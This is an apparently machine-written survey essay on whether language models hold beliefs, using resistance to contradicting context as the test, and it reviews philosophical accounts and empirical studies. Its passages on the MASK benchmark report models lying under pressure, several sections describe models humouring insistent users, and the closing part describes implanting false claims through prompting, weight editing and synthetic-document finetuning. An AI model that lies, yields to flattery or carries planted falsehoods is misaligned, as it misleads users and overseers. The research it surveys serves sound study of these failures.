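# Resistance to contradicting context as a test of belief in language models

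## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. They answer factual questions well enough that people routinely say a model "knows" or "thinks" something, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Part of the dispute concerns how easily a model's answers change. A model asked for the capital of Spain will answer Madrid, but it may answer Barcelona if a passage before the question describes Barcelona as the capital or a user insists that it is.

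Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, recorded conversations of this kind. They told models including Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner that user and model were friends, and that such a partnership needs trust. Models that had begun by rejecting the claim about Barcelona came round to it, although nobody had offered them any evidence about Spain. At least five things could be going on when a model answers "Barcelona":

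- There was no belief to begin with. The model had a habit of following "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid", and the new text set off a different habit.
- The belief changed. The model took Madrid to be the capital, treated the new text as testimony, and now takes Barcelona to be the capital, as a person might after reading that a government had moved.
- The model supposed it. It reasoned from the premise in front of it and went on taking Madrid to be the capital.
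- The model played a part. The text read like the opening of a story or a game, and the model carried on in character.
- The model humoured the user, who plainly wanted to hear "Barcelona".

Sokol and colleagues concede that a changed answer could come from several of these sources, and they add others, such as a model losing track of its earlier commitments. Their prompts discouraged merely hypothetical agreement, and they set aside explicitly hypothetical answers, but a model can suppose or pretend without making that explicit.

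The choice between the readings matters in practice, for example when an engineer tests a lie detector for language models on the Barcelona answer. If the model still believes Madrid is the capital, the detector might be right to flag the answer. If the context has changed the model's belief, the answer is sincere and flagging it would be a mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples such a test needs, partly because they cannot tell these two situations apart.

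### Weights and context

A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how training sets them. In the first phase, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. In a later phase, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one reason to take the humouring reading seriously. The information that training leaves in the weights, including the link between Spain and Madrid, is the model's *parametric knowledge*.

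The *context* is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The model converts each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next word or fragment. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. When a passage about Barcelona comes before the question, information from the passage and whatever the weights supply about Spain can both affect the prediction. Researchers call it a *knowledge conflict* when context and parametric knowledge support different answers, and *context-following* when the model's answer agrees with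 the context.

Text in the context doesn't change the model's weights. Herrmann and Levinstein note that each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. In a new conversation after the one about Barcelona, the model answers Madrid again. Some assistants seem to remember earlier sessions, but they do this by accumulating text in the context, so the change lasts only as long as that text is included. To make it last without the text, a developer has to train the model further.

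Whether such a short-lived change counts as a change of belief depends on what holds the belief. If beliefs belong to the model as defined by its weights, no conversation can revise them, and the revision reading is false. But in the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation, and that this entity has at least "quasi-beliefs". Such an entity could change its mind completely and then cease to exist when the thread ends. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia can form an opinion and forget it within an hour, and forgetting it does not show that they never held it.

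A third candidate is the persona, a stable character that the model can take on in many conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a version of this view in which separate conversations are branches of one mind. Two branches may hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment, which the paper compares to one human holding different beliefs at different times. Whether simulated characters have mental states at all is also disputed. Keeling and Street (2026) describe an "illusionist" position in which a character is only a projection in the user's mind.

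### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers of mind use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that belief in this sense requires no active reflection and implies no doubt. For example, most people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. A belief is also usually supposed to guide what its holder infers and does in many kinds of situations. Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief, and three accounts matter most here.

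Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation with that content, available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor thought of these representations as sentences in an internal language. To apply this account to a language model, we would ask whether one of its internal states encodes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and whether the model's outputs depend on that state in the right way.

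Dispositionalists define belief by a pattern of actual and possible behaviour and treat the mechanism behind it as incidental. Someone who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain tends to say so when speaking sincerely, to be surprised on learning otherwise, and to rely on it when making plans. The sincerity condition is important because a Muscovite who privately thought Stalin's purges were wrong in 1937, but kept quiet, still believed they were wrong.

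Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they tie belief to how an outside observer could interpret that behaviour. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system believes something if attributing that belief to it, together with suitable desires, captures a pattern in its behaviour and so lets the observer predict what it will do. For example, if a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on supplies, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of both actions.

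Some authors, such as Goldstein and Levinstein, combine the accounts by looking for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Interpretationists also accept that incompatible attributions can sometimes fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. In the Madrid case, if the only evidence is a one-word answer to a single question, "the model revised its belief" and "the model supposed the premise" may be two such attributions.

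Beliefs are also harder to infer in language models. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone who knows two out of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually make a fair guess at the third. An observer can safely assume that an animal wants to eat, and infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. Nobody is as sure what a chatbot wants, if it wants anything. A model that answered "Barcelona" would presumably have changed its belief if it aimed at truth, but could give the same answer without doing so if it aimed at approval. In a plain conversation the model also does little except talk, so observers have no other behavior to compare with its words.

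Belief also comes in degrees, called *credences*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard way to measure them is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if it is. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this method works poorly for language models, which cannot collect their winnings and may not care about money.

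Several other attitudes can lead to the same words as belief. *Supposition* is taking a claim as given for the sake of reasoning. If a teacher says "suppose Barcelona were the capital; where would the embassies be?", a pupil can answer "in Barcelona" without either of them believing that Barcelona is the capital. *Acceptance* is treating a claim as a premise for some purpose or in some setting, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build years of research on a theory she doubts is literally true. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. A man who believes his ladder is stable may still refuse to treat it as stable until he has checked, because a fall could injure him badly. *Pretence* is speaking or acting as if a claim were true within a performance or a game. Smith and colleagues give the example of an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things and expects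 the audience to know they are false.

Saying a sentence is therefore poor evidence of believing it unless the speaker is asserting it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." As a sincere statement it is absurd, because people who assert something vouch for their own belief in it. The absurdity disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. A model's output "Barcelona" could be an assertion, or it could be closer to reading from the worksheet.

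It can be hard to tell whether a model is pretending or believes what it says, even with a lot of behaviour to judge by. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's model, standing instructions saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to talk out of this identity that they thought it was better described as having really changed its belief than as pretending.

### Measuring the shift

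Nearly all the experiments on these questions begin from the same comparison. Write *x* for a question, *y* for an answer and *c* for a context. A model without the context gives each answer a probability p(y | x), and with the context a probability p(y | x, c). Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as the change from one to the other, and they apply the same definition to a model's choice of actions. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by asking many times, or read them off the model's output directly. Some invented figures for the Madrid case:

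| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Barcelona | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Valencia | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.01 |

One way to turn such a table into a number is the *persuasion score*, proposed in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024). It measures how far apart the distributions with and without the context are. The score multiplies each answer's probability with the context by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the one without the context, then adds up the results. The total is zero when the context changes nothing, and here it is about 3.1. It would also have been about 3.1 if the passage had moved the same probability to Valencia, because the score doesn't depend on where the probability goes.

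Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a score that measures how far the context moves the model towards a chosen target answer. In its simplest form, the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it, which gives 0.77 for Barcelona and 0 for Valencia. Both scores also detect shifts that don't change the top answer, such as a fall in Madrid's probability from 0.97 to 0.55.

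These are probabilities that the model will *say* something. A probability of 0.97 that it outputs "Madrid" differs from a credence of 0.97 that Madrid is the capital, just as an actor can be nearly certain to deliver a line whether or not they believe it. Geng and colleagues caution that what a model states may not match any belief it has internally.

The size of the shift does not show which reading is right. Three contexts could each produce the figures in the table, and so the same 0.77: an instruction to pretend that Barcelona is the capital, a news report that parliament has moved the capital there, and a friend who demands agreement. We would naturally say that the model is pretending in the first case, revising its belief in the second and humouring the friend in the third. Nguyen and colleagues make a related point about what a model ought to do. They compare "Pretend the official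 language of Austria is Tagalog" with a surprising census report to the same effect. They also note that a summary of a news article should stick to what the article says, while a critique of its objectivity may have to draw on prior knowledge. A large shift can therefore be what the task required. A small shift is also ambiguous, since a model might keep to "Madrid" because it firmly believes it or because it barely processed the passage.

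Two states that give identical probabilities now can respond differently later. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes bringing models to the same prediction about a coin in several ways, including showing them outcomes and telling them a rate, and then giving every model the same new observations. The weight models gave a stated rate relative to the new evidence varied enormously, even between two ways of asking that should have been equivalent. On this view, a test of belief has to measure how a model responds to new evidence as well as its current answer.

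### Four kinds of criterion

Researchers who want to say more than "the answer moved" have to add something to the comparison, and their proposals fall into four families.

One idea is that a model that believes a claim should respond consistently with it. If a model says that Spain's capital is Barcelona but then gives a Madrid address for the Spanish parliament, it has not thoroughly accepted the claim. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They use some of a model's responses to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, then check how well that number predicts the other responses.

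The second family of criteria is resistance. Sokol and colleagues expect at least a model's most central commitments to hold when a conversation contains pressure or general scepticism but no evidence against the claim itself. The third is responsiveness to evidence, because an attitude that no counterevidence could shift would not be much like a belief. Countries sometimes move their capitals, for example, so a model should be able to revise a belief about one. The last is an internal representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model marks claims as true or false somewhere in its computations and uses the mark in deciding what to output. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read such a property from the model's internal activity.

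Resistance and responsiveness are in tension. A model that answered "Madrid" regardless of context would pass a crude test of resistance but fail any test of responsiveness. A model can meet both demands only by being selective, changing its answer in response to good counterevidence but not in response to pressure or mere assertion. This selectivity is hard to test because a reliable report and a stranger's unsupported claim both reach a language model as text in its context.

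## The view that consistency shows belief

A model might answer "Madrid" however the question about Spain's capital is worded, deny that Barcelona is the capital, place the Spanish parliament in Madrid and book a diplomat's flight there. Assuming that the model believes Madrid is the capital lets us predict all of these responses, as well as its answers to new questions. Without that assumption, we would need to posit a separate habit for each response. For an interpretationist, this gain in prediction makes the attribution of belief correct. A dispositionalist would also count most of the pattern towards belief, whatever mechanism produced it.

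The best evidence that the gain is real comes from Smolin and Wilder. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which players hunt for a hidden enemy, and pairs of conditions from social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some of them probability judgements and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single degree of belief from each group of outputs and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions put the real outputs in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Inferring two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. The predictions also stayed accurate for decision framings and whole domains that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. They were much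 worse for weaker models, which shows that a model can fail the test.

### Ways of being consistent

A model can be consistent in one respect but not in another. A simple kind of consistency is *paraphrase consistency*, which means giving the same answer when a question is reworded, as with "What is the capital of Spain?" and "Name Spain's capital." *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses an even simpler check, asking a model the same question several times. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow task often took incompatible positions on topics including introspection and AI safety.

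A model can repeat an answer without understanding what that answer rules out. *CAPE* (2025) gives an example from personality questionnaires. Models responded similarly to statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others". They struggled with opposing statements, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", where agreeing with one should mean disagreeing with the other. A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items would produce the same pattern.

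*Logical coherence* covers these relations between claims, the simplest of which is negation. A model shouldn't affirm both that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it isn't. For implication, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, used examples like "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird". A model that affirms both should also affirm "Blackbirds have wings". By contraposition, a model that accepts that a blackbird is a bird but denies that blackbirds have wings should deny that birds in general have wings. Ward and colleagues found that some models of the time were fairly coherent on such questions, with no clear trend across models. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses implication to test credibility. If a model's stored knowledge includes "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe", the model should still affirm "Paris is in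 a European country" when the context changes.

A model can also score well on logical coherence by hardly committing to anything. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) considers a score that penalises a model only when its probabilities of affirming a claim and affirming its negation add up to more than 1. A model that affirms each with probability 0.1 gets a perfect score, because the sum is only 0.2.

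*Probabilistic coherence* applies the same idea to degrees of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should have 0.3 in no rain, and shouldn't think rain with wind more likely than rain. Five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) broke the second rule on 0 to 10% of English items. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven frontier models a harder task. Suppose a model thinks a news source has a 0.6 chance of being careful, and that its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The model should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the calculated probability with the model's direct answer. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially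 inconsistent, and remained so when he reworded the questions. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors.

The last kind of consistency is *agreement between word and action*. A model that puts the chance of rain at 90% should tell a user to take an umbrella. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that rates an event 60% likely but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such mismatches were much less common in the most capable models.

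### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some language models are required to be coherent and others are not. Those that are not resemble a library full of books that contradict each other, which isn't irrational because nothing requires a library to be coherent. The argument starts from the idea that belief aims at truth. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant.

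A model trained only to continue text has a different aim, which is to predict the next word. A false picture of the world would serve that aim well if it made prediction easier. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. It doesn't need to be coherent either, because the text it has to match is full of contradictions, whereas humans learn from the world, which contains none.

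Further training can change the aim. If people reward a model for truthful answers, representing the world truthfully can become part of the function of its internal states. Coherence then becomes a requirement, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could hold for a model that receives images of the world through a camera, or one whose developers deliberately chose true text for training. They admit that human raters reward what the raters *believe* to be true. This leaves a serious gap in the argument, because raters also reward answers that please them, and a model trained to please doesn't particularly need to be coherent.

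Coherence of credences makes sense only if a model has credences. Hofweber and colleagues define them by imagining the question "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the model's probabilities for all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). The total for ways of dissenting is ds(p). The credence is the share of assent among answers of either sort:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

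Suppose a model is asked whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, and it assigns a probability of 0.72 to assent, 0.08 to dissent and 0.20 to evasions such as "I can't discuss that." Leaving out the evasions, its credence is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. This definition of credence captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they say it would fail for a model that can lie.

The definition doesn't force cr(p) and cr(not-p) to add up to 1, but the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument from accuracy that they should. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances of each credence from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A model with credence 0.6 in both *p* and not-*p* scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true. With credence 0.5 in each, it would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the incoherent credences are less accurate in either case.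 Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whichever claims are true.

How far real models fall short depends on how researchers measure credence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the researchers took probabilities from its first output token, and by 0.122 when it stated them in words. The first method is close to the one Hofweber and colleagues propose. Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities measured the belief they inferred relatively well, especially in capable models.

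Even a clear contradiction is hard to interpret. If a model was trained first on inconsistent text and then for truthfulness, contradicting itself may mean that it is failing to be truthful or that it is successfully imitating the text. Hofweber and colleagues also hold that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. On their account, a model that says "Madrid" before a passage and "Barcelona" after it hasn't broken a norm of coherence, because such norms concern beliefs held at the same time.

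### Stated beliefs, pressure and choice

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed a practical test of belief to measure lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked each model about a proposition three times in neutral conditions, and for yes-or-no propositions they added two indirect questions on related details. If the answers conflicted, they recorded the model as having "no belief" about the proposition. Larger models passed these checks more often.

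They then put the same proposition in a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They counted the answer as a lie if it contradicted the belief the model had shown in neutral conditions. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. In a follow-up that removed the pressure, GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

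Ren and colleagues interpret a changed answer differently than a test of resistance would. They take a model's earlier consistency as evidence that it still believes "Madrid" even after it abandons that answer under pressure. They could reason this way because they excluded prompts that might really change what a model believes, such as claims of new research. A passage reporting that Spain has moved its capital is the kind of context they excluded.

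Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent when its context merely grows longer, as it does when the model reasons step by step. Ordinary test questions don't separate consistency from skill, since a model may change its answer by making a mistake or correcting one. To measure consistency alone, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct. Greater model size alone didn't improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with that training made more logical errors. So a model's beliefs may stay consistent as its context grows even when its visible reasoning contains errors.

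A model's choices can provide evidence of belief that doesn't depend on its self-reports. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Two other sets of problems used the same structure for public policies and software. The models came from four families, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. To estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to its choices on 400 problems, then tested the regression on 100 new ones.

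The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. The attribute each model named as most important matched the one the regression identified only 61.0% of the time. Near-ties between attributes explain only some of the disagreement. In 314 cases of disagreement from a follow-up experiment, Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute or the other. Deleting the one the regression identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the one the model named. The choices followed a pattern, then, but the models described it imperfectly. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak and local form of belief, and even that may be too strong, since weighting safety over durability is closer to having a preference than to believing something is true.

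### From consistency to resistance

None of these studies tests whether consistent answers survive a context that contradicts them. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that repetition alone is a poor guide to whether they will. On 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, its accuracy fell to 33.8% when it was given misleading context. In one example, a model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when six other AI agents gave that name.

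Xu and colleagues suspected that an isolated fact gives way more easily than one embedded in related knowledge. They measured this embedding with a score for *neighbour-consistency* and then tested whether it predicts resistance:

1. They chose target facts that don't change over time and gave each a set of neighbours, nearly eight on average. A neighbour is something the target presupposes, something it implies or something connected to it by theme. For Viana, these could be facts about the rest of his career.
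2. They asked the target question 30 times and each neighbouring question 10 times, and recorded the share of correct answers to each.
3. They multiplied the target's share by the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares. If the target's share is 1 and four neighbours have shares of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/4), or about 0.62.
4. They kept only targets the model had answered correctly every time, ranked them by score and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. An ordinary check of repeated answers can't tell the two groups apart.
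5. They placed misleading material before the target question. In some tests other agents gave a wrong answer, or talked about true facts concerning the wrong person. In others a document did much the same, with a source ranging from social media to an academic paper.

The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy after a single piece of misleading material, when the models answered directly.

| Model | Peers, high score | Peers, low score | Documents, high score | Documents, low score |
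|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Facts with consistent neighbours held up better in every comparison, and the gap widened under heavier pressure. When all of Qwen3's peers gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 98% to 81% for high-scoring facts and from 97% to 62% for low-scoring ones. A single peer with the right answer helped both groups considerably. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 series showed the same gap as smaller ones.

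This is the most direct evidence that consistency and resistance go together, though the score measures more than consistency. A neighbouring question raises a fact's score only if the model answers it correctly, so a model whose answers about Viana's career were consistent but false would score badly. Familiarity could also explain much of the result, because a model trained on a lot of text about someone will probably answer the neighbouring questions correctly and also keep its answer about the target fact. Contradicting context still changed answers fairly often, even for the best-supported facts.

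Xu and colleagues then trained a model to resist misleading context. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B on many paraphrases of 100 facts that were new to it, then made two copies of the model. One copy stayed fixed and was given only the question. The other was given the question after related or irrelevant text and was trained to match the first copy's probabilities. Compared with training on paraphrases alone, this *structure-aware training* barely changed accuracy on plain questions (93.0% against 92.4%) but raised accuracy under misleading context from 30.9% to 60.6%. It teaches the model to give the same answer whatever comes before the question, so it can produce resistance without making the model any better at telling good reasons from bad. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect false information from correction.

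In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested the link in another way, using probes on 12 models' internal activity. A model may be as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, yet not have ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. To measure this, they assumed, one at a time, each of the other claims that the model didn't disbelieve, and calculated the share that left its confidence in the original belief above a threshold. A belief that stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 claims has a stability of 0.88.

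They paired beliefs of equal probability but different stability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but in most of them the margin of error included zero. The result points the same way as the work on neighbours but is much weaker.

### Consistency without belief, and belief without consistency

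People are inconsistent too, so perfect coherence would be too strict a test. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise allows that a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that break those rules. This is why Smolin and Wilder treat each output as a noisy sign of belief and ask how well the belief predicts the other outputs. Their approach makes belief a matter of degree and leaves open how much predictability is enough.

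Consistency can also have sources other than belief. Nearly everything people write about Spain puts the capital in Madrid, so a system that only tracked common opinion would also answer paraphrased questions consistently and draw the right implications. The two explanations predict different answers where common opinion is wrong. Ren and colleagues recount that on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, but the trend reversed with still larger models. Simple opinion-tracking fits the early results better than the later ones, though training aimed at well-known misconceptions might account for the change. Tracking common opinion also doesn't rule out belief, since many people get their beliefs that way.

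Supposition is harder to rule out. Like the pupil told to suppose that Barcelona is the capital, a model that adopts the premise thoroughly will place the embassies and parliament there too. Consistency within a conversation therefore can't show whether the model believes the premise or only supposes it. Comparing conversations helps, because a supposition should disappear when the instruction that introduced it is removed. But if one of those conversations contradicts the claim, the consistency test becomes a test of resistance.

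A fixed persona could also produce consistency across conversations. Ward and colleagues describe models as acting out characters, which can vary in how reliably they show traits such as coherent belief. They found that a trait such as truthfulness can stay constant through a conversation in some contexts and mirror the model's earlier behaviour in others. An actor who has played one role for years will also answer consistently in character. If the persona is what has the beliefs, the consistency can still be evidence of belief, but only about that persona, and it may not carry over to other characters the same weights can produce. Smolin and Wilder's method can measure how far the beliefs of different possible holders of belief agree. As an illustration, they let a model reason about a case, split the conversation into separate continuations and inferred a belief from each. Beliefs changed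 meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so in some cases the belief of a running conversation differs from that of the model it started from.

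## The view that a belief must hold under challenge

Attributing a belief to a model helps us predict its answers only while the belief stays in place. Suppose a model says that Spain's capital is Madrid, switches to Barcelona when one user insists, and switches back when another objects. We could then predict where it will book a diplomat's flight better from who spoke to it last than from any belief we attribute to it. Reasoning and planning also require beliefs to persist. Someone who infers that an embassy is in Madrid because Madrid is the capital, and then picks an airport near the embassy, must still believe that Madrid is the capital when she picks the airport. A state that any interlocutor can dislodge can't support inference or action in this way, so on this view it isn't a belief.

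In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) includes steadiness in his account of what would count as belief in a language model. As a dispositionalist, he takes human belief to consist of dispositions, including dispositions to have conscious experiences such as surprise. Because language models presumably lack such experiences, he defines a substitute, belief*, which depends on a model's text outputs. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, uses the fact where it is relevant, rarely denies it or professes ignorance, and draws the obvious conclusions from it.

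Schwitzgebel asked GPT-4 which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and then, without explanation, technetium. The right answer is cobalt. GPT-4 kept none of its answers under what he calls "mild jostling". But when he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, GPT-4 contradicted him, and it correctly treated Paris as the capital when recommending destinations for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. He concluded that it might believe* the fact about Paris although it had no belief* about the element. He requires more steadfastness than the models of 2023 generally showed, but not perfect steadfastness, which people lack too.

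In a later article, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel explicitly requires the dispositions to be relatively stable unless new evidence against the claim appears. By then he found models' stability excellent on common knowledge but still unreliable elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places from manganese was iron, then changed its answer to cobalt by the end of the same reply. He thinks the practical difficulty is finding the boundary between a model's beliefs* and its unstable answers, and he doubts that any sharp rule will do it.

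### Certainty, centrality and hinges

People give up many ordinary beliefs easily. A woman who thinks a friend lives in Germany will drop the belief as soon as someone reliable tells her that he has moved. Sokol and colleagues were therefore looking for stronger commitments, which they call *core beliefs*. These support a whole picture of the world, and people rarely abandon them. Three different properties could make a belief hard to dislodge, and they are easy to confuse.

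*Certainty* is a high degree of confidence. A man may be certain that he had toast for breakfast, even though almost none of his other beliefs depend on it. If his wife showed him the unopened loaf, he would readily change his mind.

*Centrality* is how much else depends on a belief. W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, people have to revise some of their beliefs, and they usually prefer a revision that disturbs little else. Beliefs about breakfast lie near the edge, while arithmetic lies near the middle, where a revision would affect almost everything. A belief can be central without being certain, since a detective may organise a whole investigation around a suspect she thinks is only 70% likely to be guilty.

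*Foundational status* is different again. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people can doubt and investigate some things only because they don't doubt others, as a door turns only if its hinges stay put. These hinges, which for him include "I have hands", help determine what counts as evidence. In normal circumstances nobody infers that they have hands from evidence, and any evidence they could offer would be no more secure than the claim itself.

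These properties lead to different reactions under challenge. Suppose a speaker argues that a remark his listener made a minute ago contradicts "2 + 2 = 4". If arithmetic is central to her web of belief, she should take back the remark or question the argument, since either would disturb fewer of her other beliefs than giving up arithmetic. If arithmetic is a hinge, she may not treat the challenge as a serious question at all. Still, Quine held that no belief is immune to revision in principle, and Wittgenstein compared hinges to a riverbed, parts of which can slowly shift.

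Sokol and colleagues chose propositions that are central or foundational, and they say explicitly that certainty alone wouldn't qualify. All quantitative reasoning depends on arithmetic, and navigation, time zones and astronomy depend on the shape of the Earth. Madrid's status as capital is more peripheral, although it is connected to what people know about the Spanish monarchy and government. The researchers judged centrality by the propositions' role in human knowledge and did not measure how central each one was within each model. Xu and colleagues' neighbour scores come closer to measuring this, although they also reflect familiarity.

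### How firmly models hold implanted claims

Researchers can also study steadfastness by giving a model a new claim and seeing how well the claim stands up. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims and three ways of implanting them. They measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three components:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
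- *Robustness*: the claim survives when the model scrutinises it or someone argues against it.
- *Internal representation*: the model's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

The claims fell into four classes according to how badly they clashed with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
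| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Contradicts nothing in the training data |

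For each claim the researchers had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, complete with supporting details and consequences. They then implanted the claim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by one of three methods:

- *Prompting* puts the claim in the context. Claude wrote 20 sets of standing instructions that were meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the set that worked best.
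- *Mechanistic editing* makes a small, targeted change to the weights. An algorithm called AlphaEdit finds a layer involved in recalling the old fact and alters it so that the same subject leads to a new answer, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking a cake.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. The researchers used 40,000 of these for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

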